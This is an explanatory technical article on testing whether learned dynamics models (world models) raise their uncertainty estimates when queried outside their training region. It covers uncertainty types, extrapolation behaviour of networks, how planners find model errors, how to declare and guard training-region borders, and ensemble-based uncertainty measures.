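# Testing whether a learned dynamics model recognises when it is outside its training region

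## What the test asks and the terms it uses

A learned dynamics model, or world model, is a function fitted to recorded experience that predicts what will happen when an agent takes a given action in a given situation. Robots, driving systems and game-playing programs use such models to predict the results of possible actions before carrying any of them out. Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *World Models*, trace the term "world model" to an early design by Schmidhuber, who gave a controller an extra module of that name and trained that module to predict future inputs from past inputs and actions.

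A learned dynamics model is trained on data that cover only some states and actions, called its training region. Outside this region, the model still makes predictions, and they can be badly wrong even when its estimated uncertainty is small. A test for this problem queries the model inside and outside the training region and checks whether its estimated uncertainty increases where its error does.

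### The model and its training region

A dynamics model is usually written as p(s′ | s, a), the probability of the next state s′ given the present state s and the action a. For a cart on a straight track, the state is its position and velocity, the action is the force that a motor applies for the next tenth of a second, and the next state is the position and velocity at the end of that time. Some models return a single next state, while others return a distribution, for example a mean and a variance for each number in the state.

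To predict more than one step ahead, the user feeds each predicted state back into the model as input for the next prediction. This chain of predictions is called a rollout, and any early error becomes part of the input to later predictions.

The behaviour policy is the rule that chose the pushes during data collection. Suppose it was cautious, never pushing harder than 2 newtons and always braking well before the ends of the track. The data would then contain little besides gentle pushes at moderate speeds. The training region is the set of state-action pairs that the data cover well enough that we can expect the model to predict accurately. A query is inside, or in-distribution, if it falls within this region, and outside, or out-of-distribution, otherwise.

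The training region consists of state-action pairs, so a familiar state and a familiar action can still form an unfamiliar pair. If a behaviour policy always brakes near the buffers, the model gets plenty of data about the end of the track and about forward pushes, but none about a forward push at the end of the track. Wen, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lucid Dreaming for World Models* that a world model can predict such an unfamiliar combination as sharply as one that appeared many times in its training data. A test therefore varies the starting state and the action separately, which gives four cells.

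### Two kinds of uncertainty

If the track is slightly rough, the same push from the same position will not always carry the cart equally far. This randomness in the system itself is called aleatoric uncertainty. Repeating the push a thousand times measures the scatter but does not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data or knowledge. Nobody has recorded a 10-newton push, so many different models fit the records equally well but disagree about what such a push would do. A few recordings of that push would resolve the disagreement. *Faithful Heteroscedastic Regression with Neural Networks* (2022) defines epistemic uncertainty as the part that more data or a better model can reduce. This part should rise outside the training region, even if the track is no rougher there.

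A common way to obtain a stated uncertainty is to have the network output a mean μ and a variance σ², and to fit both by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the parameters that make the recorded outcomes most probable. *Faithful Heteroscedastic Regression with Neural Networks* credits the method to Nix and Weigend in 1994. With a Gaussian distribution, and for one component of the state, each recorded transition adds this to the training loss, up to a constant:

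(s′ − μ(s, a))² / (2σ²(s, a)) + ½ log σ²(s, a)

A larger variance reduces the first term but increases the second. For a fixed mean, the loss is lowest when the variance equals the average squared error at that state and action, which follows from setting the derivative with respect to σ² to zero. So the network learns how widely the recorded outcomes scattered around its prediction. Where data are plentiful and the predicted mean is accurate, that scatter comes from the roughness of the track, which is a source of aleatoric uncertainty.

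The formula contains no measure of the amount of data. The best σ is the same for fifty recordings with a scatter of one centimetre as for fifty thousand with the same scatter. A pair that nobody recorded adds no term to the loss, so the variance the network gives there does not affect the loss. The network might give a large variance there, but only by chance. *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* (2017), which uses the same loss, notes that this loss does not capture epistemic uncertainty.

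Changing the scoring rule does not help much. A forecaster can optimise a proper scoring rule only by giving the true probabilities, but *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) explains that this guarantee holds in expectation, as if one had infinitely many outcomes for the same input. With infinitely many outcomes, no epistemic uncertainty would remain to recover.

The stated variance can also be misleading inside the training region. The gradient that corrects the mean is divided by σ², so points that the network predicts badly and assigns a large variance affect the fit less than points it already predicts well. *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2022) proposes this explanation for a network that failed to fit a simple sine curve. Results outside the region are therefore hard to interpret until the fit inside it has been checked.

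### Why fitted networks extrapolate confidently

Many networks consist of linear layers and the ReLU function, max(0, x). Such a network divides its input space into a finite number of convex regions and applies a single affine map (a linear map plus a constant) in each. A straight line leading away from the data must eventually enter one of these regions and stay in it, and from that point the output changes at a constant rate along the line.

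Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that, under a mild condition on the weights, a ReLU classifier's confidence in some class tends to 1 as an input moves away from the origin in almost any direction. The theorem requires unbounded inputs, so it does not directly cover images, whose pixel values lie between 0 and 1. They also showed that radial basis function networks, whose units respond only near stored data points, in contrast assign almost equal probability to every class far from those points. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) addresses the problem in classifiers by adding an extra class that becomes the most probable as the input moves away from the data.

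The same geometry applies to a dynamics model, although it is not a classifier. If a ReLU network outputs μ and log σ², both change linearly with distance far from the data, and the slope of log σ² there is an incidental result of the fit. If that slope is negative, the predicted variance shrinks exponentially with distance, quite possibly while the error in the mean grows.

The mean's error outside the training data depends on the true function. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) trained small networks on x² between −3 and 3 and evaluated them out to 6 on either side. A ReLU network with slope 6 at the right edge of the data continues along roughly 6x − 9, which gives 27 at x = 6 instead of the correct 36. A network using GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that is standard in transformers, did no better far from the data. At x = 200 it returned about 1,100, while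 the correct value is 40,000. But when the target is |x|, which consists of two straight pieces joined at a corner, a ReLU network whose training data include the corner extrapolates with essentially zero error.

Rocha and colleagues draw two conditions from this. The network must be able to represent the true function exactly, and the data must contain every bend in it. The speed the cart gains is proportional to the force, so a model trained only on gentle pushes may well be right about harder ones. Air drag grows with the square of speed, so the same model's predictions will drift from the cart's true motion when it goes much faster than it did in the data. If the wheels start to slip at 8 newtons, the true function has a bend at a force beyond those in the data.

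Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, studied networks with high-dimensional inputs on eight image and text datasets. They found that as inputs became less like the training data, predictions tended to drift towards a constant rather than continue in a straight line. The constant was close to the best prediction one could make without seeing the input. They attribute this to unfamiliar inputs producing weaker signals in the later layers, until the network's fixed bias terms dominate the output. For a network that outputs a mean and a variance, the best prediction without seeing the input has a wide variance, and in their illustrative examples the predicted variance did rise as inputs moved away from the training data. This would be useful in a dynamics model, but Kang and colleagues found exceptions, including adversarial inputs, and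 do not claim to know when the tendency can be relied on.

Later work has narrowed down when each pattern applies without making either one dependable:

- *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (2025) analyses networks through a theory of their training and finds that a single normalisation layer keeps the output bounded however far the input moves, while standard networks "explode". A bounded answer can of course still be wrong.
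- Rocha and colleagues expect divergence in regression networks with few inputs and no normalisation, which describes many models of simple mechanical systems. They regard the drift to a constant as in some respects more dangerous, because a plausible middling value arouses less suspicion.
- Wen and colleagues replaced the actions in imagined rollouts with random ones and measured the entropy (the spread) of the predictions. In DreamerV3, a widely used world model, entropy rose by between 2% and 14% over four tasks. In another model, OC-STORM, it rose by between 27% and 174%. They were comparing these figures with a measure of their own, which did better, so the baselines deserve a second look from someone else.

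Models vary so much that knowing a particular model's architecture is not enough to predict how it will behave outside its training region, and someone has to query it to find out.

### The four outcomes of a query

For each query, the test establishes whether the prediction was accurate and whether the model's uncertainty was low or high. Outside the training region, the combinations are as follows.

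| | Low stated uncertainty | High stated uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction accurate | Correct generalisation. Nothing is wrong. | Needless caution. The user loses a usable prediction. |
| Prediction wrong | Confident extrapolation. This is the failure that the test looks for. | Justified warning. The prediction is useless, but the user can see that. |

A model that generalises correctly outside its training region has not failed. For example, the cart model may be both confident and right about a 5-newton push. A tester therefore cannot count every confident answer outside the region as a fault, and needs the true outcome of each query to tell which ones are wrong.

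An experiment by Rocha and colleagues shows how poorly distance from the training data can predict error. The target was sin(x² + y²), with training points at distances of 1 to 2.2 from the origin and test points out to 4. Six separately trained networks had an average error above 4 on a function that stays between −1 and 1, yet they disagreed with one another by only about a quarter of that error, which is confident extrapolation. A program that searched for a formula recovered the exact expression from the same data and was right at the distant points to within rounding error. Because the sine repeats, 56% of those points correspond to values that the training data had already covered. A detector based on distance from the training data would still have rejected them, which is needless caution.

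When the system is random, a single wrong prediction proves little. On the rough track, the cart will sometimes stop somewhere that even a perfect model gives a low probability, so a test needs repeated queries and some tolerance for noise.

### Why held-out data do not reveal the failure

The usual way to check a fitted model is to set aside some of the records, fit on the rest and measure the error on the records set aside. The same method can check calibration, the agreement between stated uncertainty and actual errors. For the cart, however, the held-out pushes came from the same cautious behaviour policy as all the others. Two models could agree on every push up to 2 newtons and both be wrong at 10 newtons, where one states an uncertainty of a centimetre and the other a metre. They would have identical held-out scores, even with more held-out data of the same sort.

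A better fit to the training data is also a poor guide to how well a network extrapolates. On the sine target, Rocha and colleagues compared a ReLU network with networks that use sine functions internally. The sine networks had a training loss between 6 and about 116 times lower, but their error at unseen distances was still 1.1 to 1.3, against 2.3 for the ReLU network. The configuration that fitted best was among the worst at extrapolating.

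### Why a planner finds the errors

Planners also query a model on situations unlike those in its records, so confident extrapolation is more than a minor defect. A planner generates many sequences of actions, uses the model to predict the result of each, and keeps those with the best predicted results. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) observes that the planner's search determines which parts of the model matter most, and that optimisation can favour actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically.

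Selection alone can cause this. Suppose 300 candidate plans all have a true cost of 10, and the model's estimate of each is off by an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The lowest estimate will typically be a little above 7. The planner picks that plan, although its apparent advantage is entirely due to error. Where errors are larger, as they often are outside the training region, the lowest estimate tends to fall even further below the true cost. The search itself can also lead outside the region. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) describes how optimised action sequences, which are not constrained to resemble the behaviour seen in training, drive the model into states that were rare or absent in training, where small errors build up over the rollout.

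In *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, Tian, Wen and Li (2026) measured the effect on published world models that predict in a latent state, a compressed internal representation of camera images. Their main planner was the cross-entropy method, which samples 300 action sequences, keeps the 30 with the lowest predicted cost, samples again around those, and repeats this for 30 rounds. They carried out the current plan in a simulator after every round. With the model DINO-WM on a task of steering through a door in a wall, the success rate peaked at 0.56 after 11 rounds and fell to 0.39 after 30, while the predicted cost kept falling throughout. By the end, the planner failed on 52% of the problems it had solved at some earlier round, and the predicted cost was no better than chance at distinguishing failed plans from successful ones.

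The size of the effect varies widely. Of thirteen combinations of model, task and planner, seven lost between 14% and 68% of the problems they had solved, and the other six lost at most 8%. The wall task is a special case because the plans there exploited position labels in the training data that did not match the images, so the effect there reflects bad data as much as extrapolation.

Tian and colleagues tried keeping the planner's actions within the range of the training data. On the wall task, the share of lost problems fell from 52% to 37%. On a task of moving a cube with a robot arm, it stayed at 16%. Only 3% of the actions in that task had been out of range before the restriction, and the failed plans were made of ordinary actions in a sequence that the model mispredicted.

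## Declaring the training region for starting states and actions

Before making any queries, the tester must write down a rule that classifies every query as inside or outside the training region. Describing the region as one that the data "cover well enough" is too vague for a test.

Chemists have long used such rules for structure-activity models, which predict a property of a molecule, such as its toxicity, from its structure. In 2004 the OECD adopted principles for validating these models, one of which is that a model should have a defined domain of applicability. Under REACH, the European Union's chemicals law, a company can use such a prediction in place of a laboratory test only if, among other conditions, the substance falls within the model's domain. A dynamics model needs a longer declaration because each query includes both a state and an action, and a planner is free to choose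 the action.

### The procedure

Take the cart from the previous section and put it on a track that runs from −1 to 1 metre. The tester works through these steps in order:

1. Choose the variables. List everything the model takes as input, with units and the length of a time step. For the cart, these are position, velocity and push, with a step of a tenth of a second.
2. Set the ranges for starting states. Inside could mean positions up to 0.6 metres from the centre and speeds up to 0.5 metres per second. The outside part needs limits too, say positions between 0.75 and 0.95 metres from the centre at the same speeds, because nobody can sample from "everywhere else".
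3. Set the ranges for actions in the same way, with pushes up to 2 newtons inside and pushes from 3 to 10 newtons outside.
4. Remove the outside part from the training data. With a simulator, this means never sampling there. With recorded data, it means deleting every transition whose state or action lies in the outside part.
5. Check for leakage, which is any other route by which information about the outside part could reach the model.
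6. Leave a buffer, a strip along the border where no training transition starts and no test query falls. For the cart, it covers positions from 0.6 to 0.75 metres and pushes from 2 to 3 newtons.
7. Write all of this down, along with the number of queries to make, and only then train the model.

The last step matters because a tester who has already seen the errors could shift the border by a few centimetres until the uncertainty appears to rise in the right place.

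If a model keeps training while an agent collects new data, its training region changes. Bykovets, Metz and colleagues (2022), in *How to Enable Uncertainty Estimation in Proximal Policy Optimization*, discuss this for agents that learn to act, not for dynamics models. An agent that trains repeatedly on a fixed batch of data can give consistent estimates for all the states in that batch. An agent that trains only on its latest behaviour has a much smaller region, limited to states along its current paths, because it forgets states it no longer visits. A dynamics model that trains mostly on recent data could forget in the same way. The tester should therefore pick one saved version of such a model, keep a copy of the data it had trained on by then, and discard any transitions that the agent recorded in the outside part.

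### The four cells

For the cart, the four cells look like this:

| | Action inside | Action outside |
|---|---|---|
| **Starting state inside** | A 1-newton push from the middle of the track. This is the baseline. | A 6-newton push from the middle of the track. Only the action is new. |
| **Starting state outside** | A 1-newton push near the end of the track. Only the state is new. | A 6-newton push near the end of the track. Both are new. |

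The baseline cell measures how well the model fits where it has data. If its predictions are poor there, a high error in another cell is only weak evidence of a problem specific to that cell.

The cell with a familiar state and a new action isolates the effect of the action. A planner changes the action first, since it starts from the real cart's current state and tries out pushes. The cell with a new state and a familiar action isolates the effect of the state. A cart can reach a new state because something knocked it there or because a rollout drifted out of the training region.

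When the starting state and the action are both new, they can together have an effect that neither has alone. A hard push in the middle of the track only makes the cart go faster, and a gentle push near the end moves it a few millimetres, but a hard push near the end can drive it into the stop.

Testing only this last cell can miss a failure, even though it is the most demanding. Suppose the model's uncertainty depends almost entirely on the cart's position and hardly at all on the push. When both are outside the training region, uncertainty would rise along with error and the model would pass. But it would still predict the result of a 6-newton push from the middle of the track without any rise in uncertainty.

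### Drawing the border by construction

The clearest border is one that the tester builds into the data. Srinivasan, Leeman and Chou (2026), in *Safety Beyond the Training Data*, trained networks to predict the motion of a simulated car, then had a controller drive it through areas that the training data left out. The car's state is its position (x, y), heading and speed, and its controls are a steering rate and an acceleration. In the basic version, they sampled uniformly with x between 0 and 5 metres, y between −5 and 5 metres, every possible heading, and speed and both controls between −10 and 10. They then made three variants:

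- They trained on y between 6 and 12 metres on either side and drove the car in the middle.
- They trained on two bands, from 2 to 5 metres on either side, and put the start and the goal in different bands. The car had to cross 4 metres for which the model had no data.
- They left out a disc with a radius of 1 metre in the middle of the floor.

With a border like this, a single inequality is enough to check whether a state is outside the training region. For the disc, it is (x − 2.5)² + y² ≤ 1. Uniform sampling also avoids accidental sparsely sampled patches within the training region and allows every state there to occur with every control.

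Declaring the training region does not guarantee dense data within it. Srinivasan and colleagues trained on a million points, but the car has four state variables and two controls, and a grid of a million points in six dimensions has only ten points along each axis. In the y direction that is about one point per metre, so a disc-shaped hole 2 metres wide is only about twice the spacing between points.

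In all three variants, the controls kept their full range. The experiments therefore cover only the two cells with familiar actions.

The controller also adds each transition it observes to its calibration data as it drives. In the first variant, the prediction errors initially fell outside the controller's computed bounds, then moved back inside as it collected observations. This adaptation is useful, but only the first few steps test how the controller handles a place for which it has no data.

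With recorded data, the tester deletes transitions instead. Radic Webster and Flach (2021) give an early example in *Risk Sensitive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning using Uncertainty Guided Planning*. They collected random transitions from cart-pole, a simulated cart with a pole balanced on it, removed those in which the pole's angle was below −6°, and trained an ensemble on the rest. The ensemble's members disagreed more in the removed region, and a planner that penalised disagreement spent less time there, though it also earned less reward. This border depends only on the pole's angle, so once again no action counts as outside the training region.

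Richter and Kilbertus (2026), in *OrthoReg*, tested the same models outside their training region in three separate ways: running past the end of the training period, starting from conditions beyond the training range, and changing the system's parameters. OrthoReg fits an equation to a system's motion and adds a neural network for whatever the equation misses. The systems have no actions. For one of them, the Duffing oscillator, the researchers also used a more drastic split. Its motion settles at one of two resting points, at about −3.2 and 3.2, depending on where it starts. They trained only on motion that settles at the positive point, then tested on motion that settles at the negative one.

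Göring and colleagues (2024) showed theoretically that, for systems of this kind, a general-purpose model cannot reliably learn the unseen side from data on the seen side. Testing on the unseen side is still useful, but a high uncertainty estimate is about the best result one can hope for.

To construct a border, the tester must control the training data. If a company hands over a finished model, the tester would have to retrain it after removing any data, and the retrained model would not be the one the company will use. The tester then needs a way to find a border in the existing data.

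### Drawing the border by distance

An obvious choice is to measure each query's distance from the training data. Fang, Yao and Cheng (2026) do this in *ATLAS* for world models that plan from camera images. They take 50,000 training states and rescale each coordinate by its mean and standard deviation. For each state on a recorded expert's path to the goal, they compute the average distance to the 50 nearest training states, then average over the path to get one score per episode. They split each set of 200 episodes at the median score and call the lower half in-distribution and the upper half out-of-distribution.

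The scores have the advantage of coming from the simulator's true states, without involving any of the models under test. But a median split always labels half the episodes inside the training region and half outside, even if all 200 came from the densest part of the data or all were far from it. The labels therefore only identify which half of the episodes is further from the data.

On a task of moving between two rooms through a narrow opening, the baseline model LeWM reached the goal in 74.8% of the nearer episodes and 41.2% of the further ones. DINO-WM reached it in about 98% of both, so the further episodes were possible, but they may have been harder for reasons unrelated to missing data, such as a longer route. Success also depends on the planner and is only an indirect measure of prediction error.

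To turn distances into a border, the tester needs a cut-off taken from the training data. One way is to compute the same score for each training point, leaving out that point's whole trajectory, and set the cut-off at the 99th percentile of these scores. The whole trajectory is left out because a point's neighbours in time are nearly identical to it and would make the typical distance far too small. The tester can then count how many queries fall outside the border, and the count could be zero.

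Distances also depend on the coordinates. Measuring position in centimetres instead of metres multiplies its contribution by 100, which is why Fang and colleagues rescale. For state-action pairs, the tester must also decide how to weigh a newton of force against a metre of position. The choice of coordinates can matter even more with learned representations. On PushT, a task of pushing a T-shaped block into place, Fang and colleagues measured how well distance from the training data predicted failures of LeWM's planner. They used the AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen failure is farther from the training data than a randomly chosen success. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Distances between features inside the model's image encoder gave an AUROC of 0.76, while distances in the final latent state, which the planner uses, gave 0.44.

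Chemical modellers often use leverage, h = xᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹x, where x describes the new molecule and X is the table of training molecules. A common rule flags a molecule when h exceeds 3p/n, with p fitted coefficients and n training molecules. Leverage measures distance from the centre of the data relative to their spread. It works when the data form a single compact cloud, but it would be lowest, indicating the least risk, in the missing disc in the middle of the car's floor, where there are no training data.

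### Estimated density and the model's own disagreement

A third option is to estimate the probability density of the training data and treat low-density queries as outside. This is closely related to distance, because the estimated density falls as the distance to nearby training points grows. If the k-th nearest of n training points lies at distance r from the query, a standard estimate of the density in d dimensions is k / (n·V·rᵈ), where V is the volume of a ball of radius 1.

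Density has an advantage for state-action pairs because it splits into two parts:

p(s, a) = p(s) · π(a | s)

Here p(s) is how often the state appears in the data, and π(a | s) is how often the behaviour policy chose the action in that state. Applying a cut-off to each gives the four cells. These cut-offs also define familiar actions separately for each state, unlike the simple ranges in the procedure above.

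In many dimensions, however, density can be misleading. Suppose the data follow a standard normal distribution in 100 dimensions. Almost all the points lie at a distance of about 10 from the centre. The density at the centre is e⁵⁰ times higher than at a typical point, so a density rule would give the centre the highest familiarity score, even though no training point is near it. Density is best used for systems with few variables, or at least checked against distances to the training points.

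The last option is to train several models and call a query outside if they disagree about it. If the test also uses disagreement as the measure of uncertainty, this is circular. Uncertainty will be high outside the border because that is how the tester drew it. Worse, confident extrapolation disappears from the outside cells. When all the models agree on the same wrong answer, the rule classifies the query as inside, and the failure turns up as an unexplained error in the baseline cell. (The section on unfamiliar starting states covers a study that chose its outside states by disagreement.)

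Disagreement can still be useful earlier. A tester might use the disagreement within an old ensemble to find places where data seem to be missing, draw a border around them by construction, and then train and test a new model.

### Leakage and buffers

Deleting the data that starts outside the training region can still leave recorded outcomes that lie outside it. A cart that starts inside the border at 0.59 metres, moving outwards at 0.5 metres per second, ends the step outside it at about 0.64 metres, so the model learns something about what happens beyond the border. A 15-centimetre buffer between the training region and the test positions largely solves this. A 1-kilogram cart that starts inside the region can move at most about 6 centimetres in one step, so no recorded outcome reaches the test positions.

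Other leaks need separate checks:

- A tester may choose the length of training, or pick the best of several models, by looking at their errors in the outside part. Richter and Kilbertus avoided this by tuning their methods only on familiar conditions. In one comparison with an older method, though, they refitted its coefficients on the changed system before scoring it there, so that score does not measure extrapolation.
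- The uncertainty estimate may come from a separate network with its own training data. Srinivasan and colleagues train a second network to predict the first one's errors, and they sampled its training data from the same restricted region. If it had seen the outside part, high uncertainty there would only show that it remembered those errors.
- Test episodes may overlap with training episodes. Fang and colleagues drew their evaluation goals from all valid episodes, and 90% of the data went into training. Some of the episodes they call out-of-distribution are therefore probably ones on which the models trained.
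- A simulator can cross the border by itself. Near the line between the two sides of the Duffing oscillator, small numerical errors can carry a simulated path across. Richter and Kilbertus inspected their trajectories for this.
- A model may use an image encoder that someone else trained on a large collection of pictures. DINO-WM uses one trained on about 142 million images, so a scene that is missing from the robot's data may not be new to the encoder.

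The buffer also keeps easy queries out of the outside cells. A push of 2.01 newtons is outside a 2-newton limit, but a model will predict its effect about as well as that of a 1.99-newton push. Too many such queries make the model look good at extrapolating.

In the first car variant of Srinivasan and colleagues, the training data stopped 6 metres from the centre line and the car drove within 5 metres of it, leaving a 1-metre buffer. Their quadcopter had no buffer, because they excluded a sphere with a 1-metre radius from the training data but let the planner go as close as 0.8 metres to its centre. The quadcopter could therefore go up to 20 centimetres outside the training region.

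Treating everything outside the training region as one group also hides how quickly the model gets worse with distance from it. Reporting results separately for near, middle and far bands helps, for example pushes of 3 to 4, 4 to 7 and 7 to 10 newtons. A model could be right in the near band, confidently wrong in the middle band, and wrong but suitably uncertain in the far band, and an average over all three might hide these differences.

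### Hard cases

**New combinations of familiar states and actions.** Separate ranges for states and actions don't identify new combinations of the two. For example, if the cart always braked at a certain position in the training data, a forward push there is new, but it is still assigned to the baseline cell if the position and the push each fall within their ranges. Srinivasan and colleagues avoid this problem by drawing states and actions independently, but recorded data come from a behaviour policy that chose actions based on the state.

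With few variables, the tester can divide the data into bins and count the examples in each combination. Ten bins each for position, velocity and push give 1,000 combinations. If a combination is empty but its state and action each occur elsewhere in the data, it is a new pair. The quadcopter's twelve state variables and four controls would give 10¹⁶ combinations, which is too many to count. For the quadcopter, the tester can instead fit a model of the behaviour policy, π(a | s), and treat actions with a very low probability in a given state as outside the training region for that state. Results for new pairs are worth reporting separately. The section on unseen actions describes an experiment that recombines familiar states and actions into new pairs.

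A straight-line estimate can be further off beyond the edge of the data than across a gap of the same width inside them. For a function of one variable whose second derivative never exceeds M in size, a straight line drawn across a gap of width h is wrong by at most Mh²/8. A straight line continued along the slope for a distance h past the edge can be wrong by up to Mh²/2, four times as much, and this limit keeps rising as h grows. In the earlier example of a network trained on x² up to x = 3, M is 2, and the straight continuation misses by exactly 9 at x = 6.

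Gaps are therefore easier to predict, but uncertainty is not necessarily easier to estimate there. Data on both sides push the members of an ensemble towards similar predictions, so they may agree across the gap even if the dynamics there are unexpected. A full test should include both kinds and score them separately.

**Many dimensions.** A common definition of extrapolation is going outside the convex hull of the data, the smallest region without dents or holes that contains all the points. In few dimensions this definition misses gaps such as the missing disc, which lies well inside the hull. It also counts nearly every new point as extrapolation when there are many dimensions.

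For normally distributed data, a new point in d dimensions lies about √d from the centre. In the direction of that point, the furthest of n training points reaches only about √(2 ln n). If √d is larger, the new point lies beyond all the training points in that direction, so it is outside their convex hull. With a million training points, this happens at around 28 dimensions. LeWM's latent state has 192 dimensions, and its training pushes the latent states towards this distribution. It would need more than 10⁴¹ training points before new ones typically fell inside the hull.

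Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun concluded in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (2021) that new samples almost never fall inside the hull of the training data above about 100 dimensions. Models often predict samples outside the hull well, so the hull is a poor border for the training region when there are more than a handful of variables.

**Sequences of actions.** A sequence of pushes can be unfamiliar even when each push in it is familiar. Ten forward pushes of 2 newtons in a row would bring the 1-kilogram cart to 2 metres per second, far above its usual speed. A cautious policy would never have made ten such pushes in a row. The failed plans that Tian and colleagues found on the cube task were also unfamiliar sequences of familiar actions.

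The declaration should state whether "action" means a single push or a sequence, and how long any sequence is. LeWM, for example, takes the last three frames as input, and each of its prediction steps covers five simulator steps, so its starting state is a short history and its action is a block of commands. If the test uses longer sequences, it can compare each one with recorded sequences of the same length and count it as familiar only if one of them is close to it.

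If the cart's motor cannot push harder than 5 newtons, a command of 10 newtons produces a 5-newton push, so the test has no true answer for a 10-newton push. Every command in the outside band from 7 to 10 newtons would then produce the same push. The tester should record both the command and the force delivered, and decide which counts as the action. A model trained on commands ought to learn the limit, but it can do so only if the training data include commands above 5 newtons.

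Some states are also impossible, such as a cart beyond the end of its track. A simulator may still return a next state for it, but an error measured against that next state is meaningless. Angles can also mislead a tester, because a heading of 350° is the same as −10°. The car's training data run from −180° to 180°, which covers every heading, so a tester who treated headings above 180° as outside the training region would be testing headings already in the data.

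### An unvisited place or a changed system

We have so far assumed that the system stays the same and that the data miss part of it. Many studies also use "out-of-distribution" for changes to the system. In *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026) try to sort out these uses by dividing one step of interaction into five parts that can each change: the distribution of starting states, the way observations arise from states, the way the agent's policy produces actions, the transition dynamics and the reward. They also distinguish changes between training and use from changes during use.

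They distinguish poor data coverage from a change in the dynamics, p(s′ | s, a). When a policy chooses actions that its dataset barely covers but the dynamics stay the same, they treat the problem as one of coverage. The four cells test coverage by varying the starting state and the action given to the model while keeping the dynamics fixed.

The difference matters because the usual uncertainty estimates are computed from the state and action alone, so they cannot detect a change in the system itself. If someone bolts a weight to the cart, the model gives the same prediction with the same uncertainty for a given position, velocity and push, but the prediction is now wrong, even in the middle of the training region. Detecting the change requires comparing the predictions with how the cart actually moves, although a model that reads several past steps might pick it up from those.

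The parameter tests of Richter and Kilbertus belong in this category. They multiplied all the parameters of a simulated pendulum by 1.2, and the models had no input that revealed the change. When they changed only the starting conditions, the errors of the three methods they compared were within about a third of one another. When they changed the parameters, the worst method's error was hundreds of times the best one's. A single "out-of-distribution" score would have combined these two results.

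The experiments of Srinivasan and colleagues are harder to classify because the researchers also altered the physics inside the areas they left out of the training data. In the disc, for instance, they added friction and a force that turned the car. Formally, this is still one system with a region missing from the training data, since position is among the model's inputs and the rules at each position never change. But the physics inside the disc can't be inferred from the training data.

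Altering the physics inside the disc makes the test much easier to score. In the basic version of the car, the equations of motion do not involve its position, so a model that learned to ignore position would predict correctly inside the disc without any data from there, and its confidence would be justified. With the altered physics, confidence in the disc is almost certainly a mistake. The alteration also makes the test harsher than most real gaps in data, where the physics usually continues in much the same way. A tester who alters the physics outside the training region should report it, and should ideally run the same queries without the alteration to see how often the model's warnings are unnecessary.

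## Choosing the measure of the model's uncertainty

Once the training region is declared, the tester needs a numerical measure of the model's uncertainty about each query to compare with its prediction error. If a planner already relies on an uncertainty estimate, the test should use that estimate, because the planner will depend on it for warnings in practice. Otherwise the tester has to choose one, and some candidates hardly respond to missing data.

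### Ensembles and their two kinds of variance

An ensemble is a set of models trained separately on the same task. In the simplest version, which the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out, each of M members predicts a single next state f_m(s, a). The ensemble's prediction is their average μ(s, a), and its disagreement is the average squared distance from that:

u(s, a) = (1/M) Σ ‖f_m(s, a) − μ(s, a)‖²

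For the cart, adding the squared position and velocity terms mixes m² with m²/s², so the tester should first rescale each state variable, for example by dividing it by its standard deviation in the training data.

Often each member gives a mean μ_m and a variance σ_m² for each state variable. The law of total variance then splits the ensemble's variance into two parts:

total variance = (1/M) Σ σ_m² + (1/M) Σ (μ_m − μ)²

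The first term averages the members' own variances and estimates aleatoric uncertainty. The second is the variance of their means and estimates epistemic uncertainty. Suppose five members predict that a 6-newton push will bring the cart to 50, 55, 60, 65 and 70 centimetres per second, each with a standard deviation of 2. The first term is 4 and the second is 50, so nearly all the uncertainty comes from disagreement between the members. For a 1-newton push, they might predict 9.8, 9.9, 10, 10.1 and 10.2, again with a standard deviation of 2. The first term is still 4 but the second is only 0.02, so nearly all the uncertainty comes from the roughness of the track.

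The tester should record the aleatoric and epistemic terms separately, because only the epistemic term can be expected to rise outside the training region. *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* measured both terms in image models. On a dataset unlike the training data, the epistemic term rose considerably while the aleatoric term stayed about the same. In a dynamics model, the aleatoric term can also be large outside the region by accident, which would make the total look like a justified warning.

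Ensembles of this kind became popular for dynamics models after Chua, Calandra and colleagues introduced PETS (probabilistic ensembles with trajectory sampling) in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (2018). They trained five networks with the Gaussian loss described earlier, each on its own bootstrap sample of N transitions drawn with replacement from the N recorded ones. Each sample therefore left out about 37% of the recorded transitions.

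PETS predicts many steps ahead by following particles, which are simulated copies of the system. Each particle draws its next state from one of the networks, and in one variant it keeps the same network throughout. The scatter among particles that share a network then estimates aleatoric uncertainty, and the differences between the networks' averages estimate epistemic uncertainty. On half-cheetah, a simulated running robot, PETS needed about an eighth as much data as Soft Actor-Critic, a strong method that uses no dynamics model. That result is about control and doesn't establish how well disagreement between the networks tracks error.

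Disagreement can also be measured as a divergence, which compares whole distributions instead of only their means. One option is to add up the Kullback-Leibler divergence from each member's distribution to the ensemble's average distribution, but this has no closed formula. Frauenknecht, Eisele and colleagues (2024), in *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself*, instead compare the members in pairs and average over all pairs. For members e and f, they compute

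D(e, f) = ½ KL(N_e ‖ N_ef) + ½ KL(N_f ‖ N_ef)

where N_e and N_f are the two Gaussian predictions and N_ef is a Gaussian between them. Its inverse variance is the average of their inverse variances, and its mean is their average weighted by inverse variance. They stop a rollout when this measure passes a threshold.

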